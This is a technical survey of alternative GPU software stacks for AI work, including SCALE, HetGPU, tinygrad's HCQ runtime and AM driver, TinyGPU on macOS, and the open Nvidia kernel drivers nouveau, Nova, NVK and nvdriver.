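Pavlidakis and colleagues used SCALE to compile thirteen CUDA projects, eight of which had no version for AMD GPUs. They ran only the projects' own tests for two of those eight, GPUJPEG and the artificial-life simulator ALIEN, and they report run times for the programs below.

| Program | Purpose | Time with SCALE | ROCm version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMGX | Solving large systems of equations | 0.77 s | No |
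| FLAME GPU 2 | Simulating many interacting agents | 1.03 s | No |
| GPU JPEG2K | Compressing images | 1.18 s | No |
| GOMC | Simulating molecules | 2.2 s | No |
| XGBoost | Training decision trees | 23 s | No |
| Faiss | Searching for similar items | 1,920 s | No |
| Thrust | General parallel algorithms | 4.7 s | Yes |
| hashcat | Recovering passwords | 7.4 s | Yes |
| stdgpu | Data structures on the GPU | 16.3 s | Experimental |
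| llama.cpp | Running Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 4-bit) | 27 s | Yes |

The times show that the programs run, but not how fast they are relative to an Nvidia GPU or another compiler, because the paper gives no such times for comparison. The paper's one systematic comparison uses Rodinia, a set of small scientific benchmarks, on an AMD GPU of the RDNA 3 generation (`gfx1100`). Counting memory allocation and copies as well as the kernels, programs compiled with SCALE ran about as fast as the ROCm versions compiled with AMD's own compiler, and some ran faster. One of the benchmarks, Hotspot3D, had no ROCm version.

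SCALE was slower than ROCm on llama.cpp and hashcat. The team gave no figures for the gap and was still looking for the cause. llama.cpp is the only language-model program tested, so its result matters more for AI work than the Rodinia result. TechSpot's *A tiny London startup built a CUDA compiler* reports a newer claim from Spectral Compute, which sells SCALE, that SCALE's code sometimes runs nearly six times as fast as code converted with HIPIFY. That figure is for selected cases, and the converted code may not be as well tuned as a program that AMD's engineers have worked on.

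SCALE's coverage of CUDA has grown quickly. The 2025 paper reported support for 47% of the CUDA runtime's functions, 22% of the driver API and 80% of the mathematical functions. The 2026 slides report 90%, 70% and 95%, along with all of cuBLAS and about three quarters of two smaller libraries. Their testing figures differ, with one slide listing 23 projects on 11 GPU architectures and the summary listing 21 applications on 14. The slides also list Nvidia's CUTLASS among the projects that run on AMD GPUs through SCALE and have no HIP version. The company still listed PyTorch among its plans when TechSpot's article appeared.

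### HetGPU

ZLUDA and SCALE both produce code for one kind of GPU at a time. *HETGPU* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that would run a single binary on GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel and on Tenstorrent's AI processors. Its compiler produces code in a common intermediate language, and a runtime translates it for whatever chip is present when the program loads. Developers would have to build their programs with this compiler, so HetGPU would not help run existing closed-source CUDA programs.

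Such a design needs considerable adaptation for Tenstorrent's chips, which consist of many separate cores with no warps and no memory shared by a block of threads. HetGPU can run a whole warp inside one core's vector unit, using masks to switch off threads that take a different branch, or spread the warp over several cores and synchronise them in software. A kernel that relies on fast shared memory needs a substitute, which HetGPU can provide, for example, by keeping all of a block's threads on one core.

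HetGPU is also meant to move a running kernel from one maker's GPU to another's. This requires saving the kernel's state in a form that doesn't depend on the chip. That is hard with optimised machine code, because its registers no longer correspond neatly to variables in the intermediate language. Possible remedies are to add points where the correspondence is exact or to optimise less. The HetGPU paper reports small overhead for migration but calls its evaluation preliminary. HetGPU uses the vendors' own drivers, so it replaces none of the layers below the runtime.

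### The licence clause on translation

A clause in Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit appears to be aimed at tools like ZLUDA. Since 2021, the online version has forbidden users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the toolkit's output "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The clause drew wide attention in March 2024, a few weeks after Janik published the AMD-funded code, when users noticed it in the copy of the licence installed with the toolkit.

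The PTX inside a finished CUDA program is output of the toolkit, so the clause's wording seems to cover what ZLUDA does. It fits SCALE much less well, because SCALE compiles the developer's source code and nvcc never produces anything to translate. It is also unclear whom the clause binds. A developer who installs the toolkit accepts the licence, but a person who runs someone else's program on a Radeon card may never have seen it.

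No lawsuit under the clause is publicly known. When Janik removed the AMD-funded code, he said he had received no legal threats and no communication from Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA*. The reason AMD's lawyers gave him concerned AMD's own email, and it is unknown whether they also had Nvidia's licence in mind. Spectral Compute joined Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups, in June 2026, and one of its managers told reporters that the company was on good terms with both chip makers. That suggests Nvidia tolerates recompiling from source, but it is weak evidence about translating binaries. A company that planned to rely on ZLUDA would have to decide without a court ruling or a public statement from Nvidia on how it interprets the clause.

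## How tinygrad controls GPUs without the vendor's runtime

ZLUDA and SCALE replace Nvidia's software with AMD's, so programs that use them still reach the GPU through AMD's runtime. tinygrad, an open-source machine-learning framework from tiny corp, can run without either vendor's runtime. Its Python code generates the GPU kernels and does the work of the runtime and the userspace driver. On some GPUs, it also replaces the kernel driver.

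### One launch, step by step

The kernel that Finn followed through CUDA added about a million pairs of numbers in 4,096 blocks of 256 threads. tinygrad would launch the same job in six steps:

1. Its allocator reserves three stretches of GPU memory, 4 MB each, for the two inputs and the result. The allocator caches buffers, so later launches can often reuse the same memory.
2. tinygrad writes source code for the kernel, calls a compiler to turn it into machine code, and loads the result into GPU memory.
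3. It writes the kernel's arguments, here three memory addresses, into a region reserved for arguments.
4. It builds the command packets, which tell the GPU to wait for earlier work, run the kernel and then write a number to memory.
5. It places the packets in a command queue, advances the index that marks the newest entry and writes to the doorbell.
6. The GPU fetches the packets and runs the kernel, while the CPU checks the agreed memory address until the number appears.

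tinygrad's *HCQ Compatible Runtime* describes the interface for the last three steps, which the AMD and Nvidia back ends share. HCQ stands for hardware command queue. In Python, the launch looks roughly like this:

```python
HWQueue().wait(gpu.timeline_signal, 41) \
         .exec(add_program, args, (4096, 1, 1), (256, 1, 1)) \
         .signal(gpu.timeline_signal, 42) \
         .submit(gpu)

gpu.timeline_signal.wait(42)
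```

The timeline signal is a number in memory that goes up by one with each job. Here the previous job's number is 41, so the GPU starts the addition only once the signal reaches 41, and writes 42 when it finishes. The last line makes the CPU wait for 42, and the wait times out after 30 seconds unless the programmer sets another limit.

Copies go through a separate queue to the GPU's copy engine. Because copies and kernels can wait on the same signal, the GPU can keep them in order without help from the CPU. A signal can also store the time the GPU wrote it, so tinygrad can time a kernel without the vendor's profiler.

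Training repeats the same launches thousands of times, so a part of tinygrad called HCQGraph builds the series of commands once and then changes only the values that differ between runs. CUDA Graphs serves the same purpose in Nvidia's stack.

### Fewer layers than CUDA

With PyTorch and CUDA, a matrix multiplication passes through four layers inside the application's process before it reaches the GPU: PyTorch, cuBLAS, the CUDA runtime and libcuda. tinygrad does all of this work in one Python package. The table compares CUDA with the two ways of running tinygrad.

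| Job | PyTorch with CUDA | tinygrad with the vendor's kernel driver | tinygrad controlling the card over PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the GPU kernel | cuBLAS | tinygrad | tinygrad |
| Accept the launch call | CUDA runtime | tinygrad | tinygrad |
| Write commands, ring the doorbell | libcuda | tinygrad | tinygrad |
| Create queues, map memory | Nvidia's kernel driver | Vendor's kernel driver | tinygrad |
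| Run the GPU's small processors | Nvidia's firmware | Vendor's firmware | Vendor's firmware |

An ordinary CUDA launch never enters the kernel driver, so a replacement userspace driver handles nearly everything that happens during a launch. Data transfers also stay within the CUDA runtime and the userspace driver, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia GPUs.

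Fewer layers do not necessarily make launches faster. tinygrad describes its queues as a way around the overhead of HIP and CUDA but gives no measurements, and Python is much slower than the compiled code in a vendor's runtime. HCQGraph addresses this by keeping most of the Python work out of repeated launches.

A user can also run tinygrad on top of Nvidia's software. Its NV runtime writes the GPU commands itself, while its CUDA runtime goes through Nvidia's userspace driver. The vendor layers a tinygrad program runs on therefore depend on which runtime it uses.

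### Using the vendor's kernel driver

On Linux, tinygrad can leave the vendor's kernel driver in place and send it requests directly. On AMD GPUs, these requests go to KFD, the part of amdgpu that handles compute work. amdgpu-userland's *Scheduling commands to gpus with User Queues* explains how a program submits work this way. The program allocates memory for a ring buffer of commands, makes that memory visible to the CPU, and asks the kernel driver to create a queue from it. After that, the program writes commands into the buffer and signals the GPU through the queue's doorbell, without involving the kernel driver.

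The Nvidia back end works the same way with Nvidia's kernel modules. tinygrad's launch command has to include the descriptor, which Nvidia calls Queue Metadata (QMD), that Finn saw in CUDA's command stream. LibreCUDA, a separate project, also combines direct requests to the kernel driver with its own QMDs.

Nvidia's compiler usually still produces the machine code. xl0's tutorial *Running kernels without CUDA libraries* runs a small kernel on an Nvidia GPU with help from tinygrad's code, but first compiles the kernel into a cubin with nvcc. tinygrad can also compile with NAK through its NIR back end.

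Hardware details are easy to get wrong. In 2024 Felix Kuehling, the long-time architect of KFD at AMD, reviewed the first version of tinygrad's KFD back end. He pointed out that AMD's packet processor can start reading a packet as soon as its header looks valid, even before the program rings the doorbell. tinygrad wrote the header first, so the GPU could have run a half-written packet. The tinygrad developer who replied had not expected this and promised to write the header last.

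Kuehling found other problems in the same code:

- It reused one completion signal for several copies, so the CPU could stop waiting before the last copy had finished.
- It noticed that a queue had overflowed only after the overflow had corrupted it.
- It did not align memory so that the GPU could use large pages, which slows down access.
- Because it went around AMD's runtime, rocm-gdb, AMD's debugger for GPU kernels, would not work.

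These were faults in new code, and Kuehling asked readers to treat his notes with caution. The rising numbers in today's timeline signal seem to avoid the problem with reused signals. The loss of the debugger comes from the design itself, since rocm-gdb relies on the runtime that tinygrad leaves out.

### An AMD executive's Python driver

In March 2026, Anush Elangovan, a corporate vice president at AMD, published a similar userspace driver in Python as an experiment and said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had written all of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python*, the driver communicates with the existing kernel driver through the same device files as other compute software. It allocates memory, creates queues, submits launch packets and synchronises the CPU with the GPU.

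Elangovan wrote that tinygrad's driver had inspired him and that he wanted his own to stress-test the copy engine (SDMA) and debug cases where computation and communication overlap. Phoronix's *AMD engineer leverages AI to help make a pure Python AMD GPU* similarly describes a tool for exercising and debugging ROCm code. A test program that skips most of ROCm helps because any fault that still appears cannot come from the skipped layers.

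The driver is a debugging tool, not a replacement for ROCm. It is better evidence of how open AMD's kernel interface is than of what coding tools can do, because amdgpu still handles most of the difficult work. Elangovan also works for AMD. The code mentions a possible future back end, named after tinygrad's AM, that would control the card over PCIe, but the published version needs amdgpu.

### The AM driver for AMD GPUs

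tinygrad's own driver, AM, replaces amdgpu, AMD's kernel driver. PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the computer, makes the card's registers and memory appear as ranges of addresses. A program with permission to use those addresses can operate the card without a kernel driver written for it. To use AM, users unload amdgpu and run tinygrad with the AMD device selected. AM supports the RDNA3 and RDNA4 generations. tinygrad also runs on RDNA2 cards, but it still needs amdgpu for them.

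A GPU cannot run kernels as soon as it has power. A driver first has to load firmware into its small processors and start each component. amdgpu does this when Linux loads it, but AM runs inside the application, so it has to work out the card's condition every time a tinygrad program starts. AM distinguishes three states:

- **Nothing has initialised the card.** AM carries out the full setup.
- **amdgpu has initialised the card.** AM cannot rely on the settings that amdgpu left behind, so it resets the GPU and then carries out the full setup.
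- **AM has already initialised the card.** AM sets up only the compute and graphics block and the copy engine again, and leaves the rest running.

The shortcut in the last case works because AM keeps the other components' data in a separate area of GPU memory that later programs never overwrite. AM also writes a mark to a spare GPU register so that the next tinygrad process can recognise a card that AM has set up. Without the shortcut, every short Python script would have to wait for a full start. A user who suspects the card is in a bad state can force a full reset, which reloads all the firmware.

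AM uses one compute queue. AMD's compute hardware has several pipes, each of which can switch between several queues. According to *Documentation/gpu*, a patch proposed for the Linux kernel's manual, a pipe works only on queues that the driver or scheduler has mapped to it. The MES firmware normally chooses those queues. AM binds its queue directly to the command processor, MEC, at pipe 0, queue 0, partly to avoid trouble with MES. Because AM has only one queue, it has nothing to schedule. It treats the copy engine the same way, with one queue.

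AM also keeps memory management simple. A GPU can keep separate address spaces for different programs, each with its own page tables, which translate the addresses a kernel uses into physical memory addresses. AM sets up only one address space, with a three-level page table that covers up to 512 GB. If a computer has several cards, AM places them all in that space, so an address refers to the same memory whichever card uses it. This makes it easier for one GPU to read another's data.

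AM does not replace AMD's firmware. In *TinyGPU Setup on macOS*, pythoninthegrass notes that tinygrad downloads firmware files from public Linux and ROCm repositories the first time someone uses an AMD GPU. MEC runs AMD's closed code under AM, as it does under amdgpu, so a limit in that firmware could still apply.

tiny corp sells computers for this software, and they show what controlling the hardware directly can offer. One model, from November 2026, has four Radeon AI Pro R9700 cards and sixteen solid-state drives. TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* reports that tinygrad now includes a driver with which the GPUs operate the drives themselves, so the data need not pass through the CPU. The company says that the machine generates 40 tokens per second with Kimi K3, an open-weight model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody outside the company had tested this.

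The claim depends on more than the driver. Kimi K3 needs at least 55 GB of weights for every token, and the drives together deliver 238 GB per second, enough for only about four tokens per second. To reach 40 tokens per second, the GPUs' 128 GB of memory would already have to hold nearly all the weights each token needs, or the machine would have to use fewer bits per weight.

*Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM* (Amir, 2026) describes a tinybox with four MI300X cards. tinygrad's list of supported AMD generations does not mention these cards, and their 768 GB of memory would not fit into the 512 GB that AM's page table covers. The machine may run on amdgpu, or tinygrad may have added a larger layout without updating its documentation.

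### Nvidia GPUs on a Mac

macOS has no Nvidia driver to send requests to, so on a Mac tinygrad has to do the kernel driver's job for Nvidia cards too. It relies on the GSP for much of this. Tom's Hardware's *Tiny Corp successfully runs an Nvidia GPU on Arm MacBook through USB4* reports that tinygrad's Nvidia driver works only on GPUs with a GSP. It lists the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series as supported and says that the RTX 20 series might work with extra effort.

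Drivers other than Nvidia's can load the GSP firmware, as the free driver Nouveau does, according to Nvidia's explanation in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. An independent driver can therefore leave the most complicated work to Nvidia's firmware, but it cannot easily change what that firmware does. On the newest generations, including Blackwell, the driver passes a hash, a public key and a signature to a security processor on the GPU, which starts the firmware only if they match, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.

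The TinyGPU app connects tinygrad to an external GPU on a Mac. An earlier version required users to turn off System Integrity Protection, the macOS feature that stops programs from changing protected parts of the system. On 1 April 2026 tiny corp announced that Apple had approved the driver, so users can now install it with the protection on. PC Gamer's *Apple rubberstamps an open source driver to allow Nvidia GPUs to run* adds that AMD and Nvidia approved it too. That is probably a misreading, because the company's post, reproduced in the article, mentions only Apple's approval of a driver for both makers' cards.

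tinygrad's *TinyGPU* calls this a driver extension, and its instructions send users to the Driver Extensions page in the Mac's settings. Driver extensions run outside the operating system's kernel with limited rights, so a fault in one is less likely to crash the whole computer. Ahmed, in *Someone finally got an RTX 5090 running on a Mac*, instead calls it a kernel extension, which would run inside the kernel, but tiny corp's own description is more reliable here.

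The current requirements are macOS 13 or later, a USB4 or Thunderbolt port, and an AMD card from RDNA3 onwards or an Nvidia card from Ampere onwards. The GPU can compute but cannot drive a display. For AMD cards, a script installs AMD's comgr library. For Nvidia cards, users run nvcc through Docker Desktop, which can run Linux software on a Mac. The Mac has no Nvidia driver, but Nvidia's compiler and assembler still produce the GPU kernels. With the earlier version, tiny corp had offered NAK, which avoids this dependence.

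### How fast TinyGPU runs

The best-known test is by Alex Ziskind, a YouTuber who connected an RTX 5090 to a Mac Mini with Apple's M4 Pro chip. Ahmed reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, produced about 7.48 tokens per second on the RTX 5090. llama.cpp was about ten times faster on the Mac's own GPU, using Metal. However, the first token appeared three to four times sooner on the RTX 5090 than with Metal.

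Ziskind blamed inefficient GPU kernels for the low speed. The card's memory can deliver 1.8 TB per second, but the test reached only 33 GB per second, less than 2% of that. A GPU has to read nearly all of a model's weights to generate each token, and 33 GB per second divided by 7.48 tokens per second is 4.4 GB per token, about the size of an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights. Since 33 GB per second is several times what a USB4 cable can carry, the GPU must have been reading the weights from its own memory. The cable was therefore probably not the main limit, although the delay it adds to each exchange with the CPU could have slowed the test somewhat.

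PC Gamer drew a different conclusion from the same video, reporting that all three RTX 50 cards Ziskind tried produced considerably more tokens per second than the M4 Pro. The two reports may be using different baselines, though neither article settles this. tinygrad can also run on the Mac's GPU through Metal, so the Nvidia cards could have beaten the M4 Pro running tinygrad and still lost to it running llama.cpp, which has heavily tuned Metal kernels.

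A later test supports the less favorable account. Plugable's *Introduction to TinyGPU Driver for macOS to Enable eGPU Compute* (2026) tested a Radeon 9070 and an RTX 5070 with an M2 MacBook Pro, using tinygrad's own language-model demo. The setup worked, but neither card ran the demo much faster than the laptop alone. Plugable gave no figures, but it sells external GPU enclosures and would have benefited from a better result.

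Plugable suspected Docker might be slowing the Nvidia card. This is unlikely once a model is running, because Docker runs only the compiler, and tinygrad can store compiled kernels for reuse. The setting that makes tinygrad search for faster kernels probably matters more. tinygrad's instructions recommend it as an extra step, but it is unclear from the reports whether the testers used it.

These tests show that tinygrad can start a Blackwell GPU and run a language model on it without Nvidia's kernel or userspace drivers, a considerable achievement for a small company. The results were slow mostly because of tinygrad's GPU kernels, which the company can improve without changing the driver.

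### What the small design gives up

amdgpu is much larger than AM partly because it lets many programs use one GPU safely. Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes how a newer interface in amdgpu does this, and KFD works in a similar way. If programs create more queues than the hardware has places for, the scheduling firmware takes turns among them according to their priority and the time they have used. If the driver needs to move data in memory, it pauses the queues, moves the data, updates the page tables and lets the queues continue.

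AM cannot share a GPU between programs, because its single queue belongs to one tinygrad process. With amdgpu unloaded, the computer's AMD cards cannot draw the desktop either. These limits hardly matter to a company that gives each GPU to one training job, but a cloud provider that divides a GPU among several customers could not use AM.

When a program requests a queue from amdgpu, the kernel driver checks the addresses the program supplies and rejects invalid ones. It also protects the memory used to signal to other programs that work has finished, so a malicious program cannot send a false signal. With AM, the program that launches the GPU kernels also writes the page tables, so nothing else checks them. Tom's Hardware was right to warn that bypassing the kernel driver would break multitasking, but wrong that it would also break virtual memory. AM has virtual memory, with one address space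 and no isolation between programs.

Many computers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. tinygrad lists a system without an IOMMU as a requirement for the copy engine and for direct transfers between GPUs. On such a system, a mistake in AM's page tables could let the GPU overwrite memory that belongs to another program or the operating system.

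amdgpu can often reset one stuck queue while the others continue, but AM's documented remedy is to reset the whole card. The HCQ interface treats a back end as unable to recover from errors unless its developers specify otherwise. When Kuehling raised the problem of queue overflows in 2024, the tinygrad developer answered that crashing the process was acceptable for the time being, as long as the crash was not silent.

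A crash is tolerable if the program saves its progress regularly and nothing else is using the machine. A training job can then reload its last saved state and continue, and the wait is shorter because AM starts quickly on cards it has already set up. Crashes are more disruptive with more GPUs, because a job that spreads one model over many cards usually has to stop when any of them fails.

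## Open kernel drivers for Nvidia GPUs and their readiness for compute

tinygrad's AM driver gives a whole GPU to one process, which suits a machine that does nothing but train. On most Linux computers several programs share the GPU, so they need a driver inside the operating system. For Nvidia GPUs, people often confuse four open projects. Nvidia's open kernel modules, nouveau and Nova are all kernel drivers, and only one of them can control a given GPU at a time. NVK is a userspace driver for Vulkan, so it needs a kernel driver below it. At present that is nouveau, and Nova should take over the role later.

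The kernel driver largely determines whether a machine can run CUDA programs. libcuda sends requests in the format that Nvidia's kernel modules accept. Nouveau and Nova have different interfaces, so libcuda doesn't work with either. A newer project, nvdriver, imitates Nvidia's interface, so libcuda can run on top of it.

| Kernel driver | Userspace software above it | GPUs | Runs CUDA? | State in December 2026 |
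|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's open kernel modules | Nvidia's closed libraries | Turing and later | Yes | Nvidia's default |
| nouveau | Mesa, including NVK | Late 1990s to Blackwell | No | Part of Linux, in regular use |
| Nova | Mesa's NVK later, perhaps also CUDA | Turing and later | No | Part of Linux, unfinished |
| nvdriver | Nvidia's closed libraries | Maxwell to Rubin, by its own claim | Yes, on some cards | Experimental |

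### Nvidia's open kernel modules

Nvidia publishes the source code of its five open kernel modules with every driver release, under the MIT and GPLv2 licences. The main one, `nvidia.ko`, controls the GPU, and `nvidia-uvm.ko` manages memory that the CPU and GPU share. Two more handle displays and the connection to Linux's graphics system, and `nvidia-peermem.ko` lets network cards reach GPU memory. Nvidia also ships closed versions, which it builds from the same source, but a machine can load only one version.

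The first open release, in 2022, focused on data-centre GPUs, and its code for consumer cards was alpha quality. Tweakers' *Nvidia gaat standaard de opensourceversie van zijn Linux-gpu-drivers installeren* (2024) reports that Nvidia first certified consumer cards for the open modules with driver release 550. By then, these cards ran about as fast with the open modules as with the closed ones in Phoronix's benchmarks.

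The open modules are ready for compute, since Nvidia's own CUDA stack runs on them, but they give outsiders limited independence. Nvidia requires the modules, firmware and userspace software to come from the same release, so a developer who changes the modules has to port the changes to each new release or stay on an old version of CUDA. This hardly matters for a one-off experiment like that of Yan and colleagues, who had to modify the modules only once to watch the doorbell.

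### Nouveau and its dependence on the GSP's message format

Nouveau has existed since about 2009. For most of that time, Nvidia published little about its hardware, so nouveau's developers reverse engineered each chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* lists support for architectures from NV04 (late 1990s) through Ada, and the driver has since gained support for Blackwell.

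On GPUs with a GSP, nouveau puts its requests in one message queue, and the GSP's firmware writes the results to another. Each request has a queue header, a second header with the number of the function to run, and the function's parameters. A message can be at most 16 pages of memory, usually 64 KB, so nouveau splits longer ones and marks the later pieces as continuations. For each request, the developers choose whether the driver waits for the answer, checks for it repeatedly or carries on without it.

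The queue header's name begins with `r535`, and the documentation links to the source code of Nvidia's driver release 535. Nouveau's developers no longer have to work out how each new chip manages its memory, but they must follow a message format that Nvidia designed for its own driver and can change.

Supporting both old and new GPUs in one driver also causes faults. During work on Linux 6.19, developers changed how nouveau prepares a piece of firmware at boot. Newer GPUs don't use that firmware, and RTX 50 cards, Nvidia's current consumer generation, began to freeze at boot. The developers had also copied the change into earlier releases, from 6.16 onwards, so the fault could affect people who had not moved to 6.19. Phoronix's *Linux 6.19-rc5 To Fix Broken Nouveau Driver With Newer NVIDIA GPUs* reports that Dave Airlie wrote the fix, which skips this firmware on the newer GPUs. The repair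 was easy, but the bug reached users before anyone caught it, so a company with thousands of GPUs would have to test each kernel update itself.

### Why Nova supports only GPUs with a GSP

Engineers at Red Hat and Nvidia are writing Nova to succeed nouveau on Turing and later GPUs. According to Rust for Linux, nouveau was designed before the GSP existed and has become relatively hard to maintain. The GSP firmware now contains most of the hardware details that nouveau's developers had to reverse-engineer, so a driver that always has a GSP can be much smaller and simpler. To support Volta as well, Nova's developers would need a second design, with their own code for the work that the firmware does on later chips.

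The decision leaves owners of older cards with nouveau or Nvidia's closed modules. It also makes Nova permanently dependent on signed firmware that only Nvidia can change.

Nova has two main parts. nova-core starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it. nova-drm builds on nova-core and gives programs the standard interfaces of DRM (Direct Rendering Manager), the part of Linux that handles GPUs. Other drivers can use nova-core. One planned driver would use the firmware to present a single GPU as several virtual ones, so that each virtual machine gets its own and runs its own copy of Nova. This would leave less software running on the host machine, where a crash would affect every customer. The conference abstract *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) also lists fwctl, a Linux interface for sending management commands to a device's firmware.

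### Nova's progress from 2025 to Linux 7.3

Nova's first code, prepared for Linux 6.15, was 1,207 lines long. According to Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15*, roughly 700 of those lines were Rust and the rest were documentation. The developers chose to add the driver to Linux piece by piece because reviewing a finished one all at once would have been a huge job.

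In November 2025 the developers merged the code that completes the GSP's start-up. Hubbard (2025), in *nova-core: Complete GSP boot and begin RPC communication*, posted the log from his test machine. It records these steps:

1. Nova identifies the chip as a GA104 of the Ampere generation and confirms that the GSP's processor is running.
2. The GSP sends a message of 6,376 bytes with commands for the CPU to carry out, and Nova runs them.
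3. The GSP sends a few log messages and then a signal that its initialisation is complete.
4. Nova requests a block of fixed information about the GPU. The GSP returns 1,736 bytes, from which Nova reads the card's name, NVIDIA RTX A4000.

Alexandre Courbot, the Nvidia engineer who merged the code, called this a milestone, though he noted that it did nothing beyond reporting its name. Nova could not yet create a command queue for an application or run a GPU kernel.

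The changes for Linux 7.2 extended Nova's start-up code to more chips (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*). Earlier GPUs start the GSP using a small processor called SEC2. Hopper and Blackwell use a different one, the Foundation Security Processor, so Nova needed separate code for them. The developers also added support for the GA100, the chip in Nvidia's A100 accelerator. Nova can now shut down properly too, by notifying the GSP when it unloads and running Nvidia's clean-up firmware. Previously, anyone who unloaded the driver had to reset the GPU by hand before loading it again.

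Nova-drm is the part of Nova that applications would use, and nova-core is the part that controls the GPU. Nova-drm had no way to call functions in nova-core until 29 June 2026, when Krummrich (2026) accepted the patches for this in *enable calling into nova-core*. According to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support*, the developers consolidated the start-up code for physical and virtual GPUs and improved support for Hopper and Blackwell for Linux 7.3.

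Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026, is the latest stable version, and TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) expects version 7.4 around 20 December. Nova's two lead developers described its state at a conference in Prague two weeks before the 7.3 release. According to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*, Nova could start the GSP on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell, and some basic functions worked. Support for compute through Vulkan or CUDA was still planned, so Nova in Linux 7.3 is no use for running neural networks. The maintainer of the stable kernels plans to make 7.3 this year's long-term release. Such releases mostly receive fixes, so servers that stay on 7.3 will probably keep this early version of Nova.

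Nova's developers want it to eventually replace Nvidia's open kernel modules, but it does not offer the same interface, so the userspace software will have to change. Mesa's developers can adapt NVK, but only Nvidia can adapt libcuda, because nobody else has its source code. Nvidia is at least considering it. The December 2025 programme of the *Nova GPU Workshop* at the Linux Plumbers Conference lists a session by Nvidia's John Hubbard on Vulkan compute, CUDA and OpenCL as interfaces for Nova.

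If Nvidia adapts libcuda, Linux could run CUDA without extra kernel modules, although libcuda would probably stay closed. Larabel's *NVIDIA Highlights Their Open-Source vGPU Upstreaming Work Built Atop Nova* describes the work as an effort to bring Nova "into a usable state". Nvidia's engineers are clearly investing in the driver, but the company has given no public date for CUDA on it.

### NVK for AI work

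NVK is much further along than Nova, and it already runs compute programs on top of nouveau. In August 2025 it passed Vulkan's conformance tests on Blackwell, which check that a driver follows the specification but do not measure its speed. NVK also lets programs use the tensor cores, though Herbst's list of supported number formats did not include bfloat16.

Mesa also provides OpenCL, an older cross-vendor programming interface for compute, through its Rusticl component. Phoronix ran Rusticl on top of NVK in its comparison with Nvidia's driver, *Open-Source Nouveau+NVK vs. NVIDIA 580 Linux Gaming/Graphics & Compute Driver Performance* (2025). An OpenCL program can therefore use an Nvidia GPU without any of Nvidia's userspace code. This does not help most AI software, because PyTorch and the programs built on it use CUDA on Nvidia hardware.

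The most relevant speed measurement is still Herbst's matrix benchmark, in which NVK ran at 70 to 92% of the speed of Nvidia's Vulkan driver, depending on the version. The benchmark does not measure the gap between Vulkan programs and CUDA, which multiplies the slowdown. If a Vulkan program on Nvidia's driver took twice as long as PyTorch with CUDA, and NVK slowed the whole program as much as it slowed the benchmark, the program would take between 2.2 and 2.9 times as long on NVK as PyTorch takes with CUDA. This estimate is rough because a real model also spends time on memory traffic and launches, which NVK may handle better or worse than it handles a small matrix test.

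Game benchmarks offer a broader but less relevant comparison, because games depend heavily on graphics hardware that neural networks never use. Phoronix's *NVK Vulkan Performance Improving With Mesa 26.2 Against NVIDIA Proprietary Driver* reports steady gains over the previous version of Mesa and a result very close to Nvidia's in Serious Sam 2017. Most games, especially newer ones, still ran significantly slower on NVK than on Nvidia's driver. These results are weak evidence about the speed of matrix multiplication, but they suggest that NVK still needs a lot of general optimisation.

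The biggest gap for AI is CUDA. Without libcuda, the libraries that depend on it don't run, including cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between GPUs. To train on several cards with NVK, a developer would have to write the communication code as well as the GPU kernels, and the kernel driver would have to support fast transfers between the cards.

A new feature in Mesa does let NVK run some code that Nvidia compiled for CUDA, including a neural network, without libcuda. Many games use DLSS, Nvidia's software that enlarges low-resolution images with a neural network. DLSS comes as cubins, the files that hold finished SASS. The Vulkan extension `VK_NVX_binary_import` lets a game pass a cubin to the driver, which loads it into GPU memory and launches it like any other kernel. Developers added the extension to NVK for Mesa 26.2 but left it off by default because of known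 bugs.

The feature works only if the cubin contains SASS for the installed GPU. When it doesn't, Nvidia's own Vulkan driver can translate PTX instead, but Phoronix's *Open-Source NVIDIA NVK Vulkan Driver Now Supports DLSS* notes that Mesa has no way to translate PTX into NIR, the form its compilers use. Such a translator looks feasible, since ZLUDA does a similar job for AMD GPUs, but it would not replace the CUDA runtime and libraries. A PyTorch program launches its kernels through libcuda, and no such library exists for NVK.

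### nvdriver keeps CUDA and replaces the main kernel module

nvdriver takes the opposite approach to NVK. It keeps Nvidia's userspace software and replaces the main kernel module, `nvidia.ko`. Eric Hartford, who previously worked at Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and eBay, started the project at his company QuixiAI and released it under the MIT licence. According to the Russian news site CNews' *Новую видеокарту покупать не нужно. Написан драйвер, отключающий все ограничения Nvidia* (2026), version 0.1.0 came out on 29 November 2026. Version 0.2.0 followed on 1 or 2 December, depending on the report.

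Hartford's team used AI tools to reverse-engineer Nvidia's module and write a replacement, nvdriver, mostly in Rust. CUDA, PyTorch, NCCL and Nvidia's other kernel modules run with it unchanged, according to the project's description, quoted in Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks*. Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* reports that users still need the firmware and the userspace driver from Nvidia's own package. A program on nvdriver therefore still runs through libcuda and Nvidia's firmware, and only the code between them is independent.

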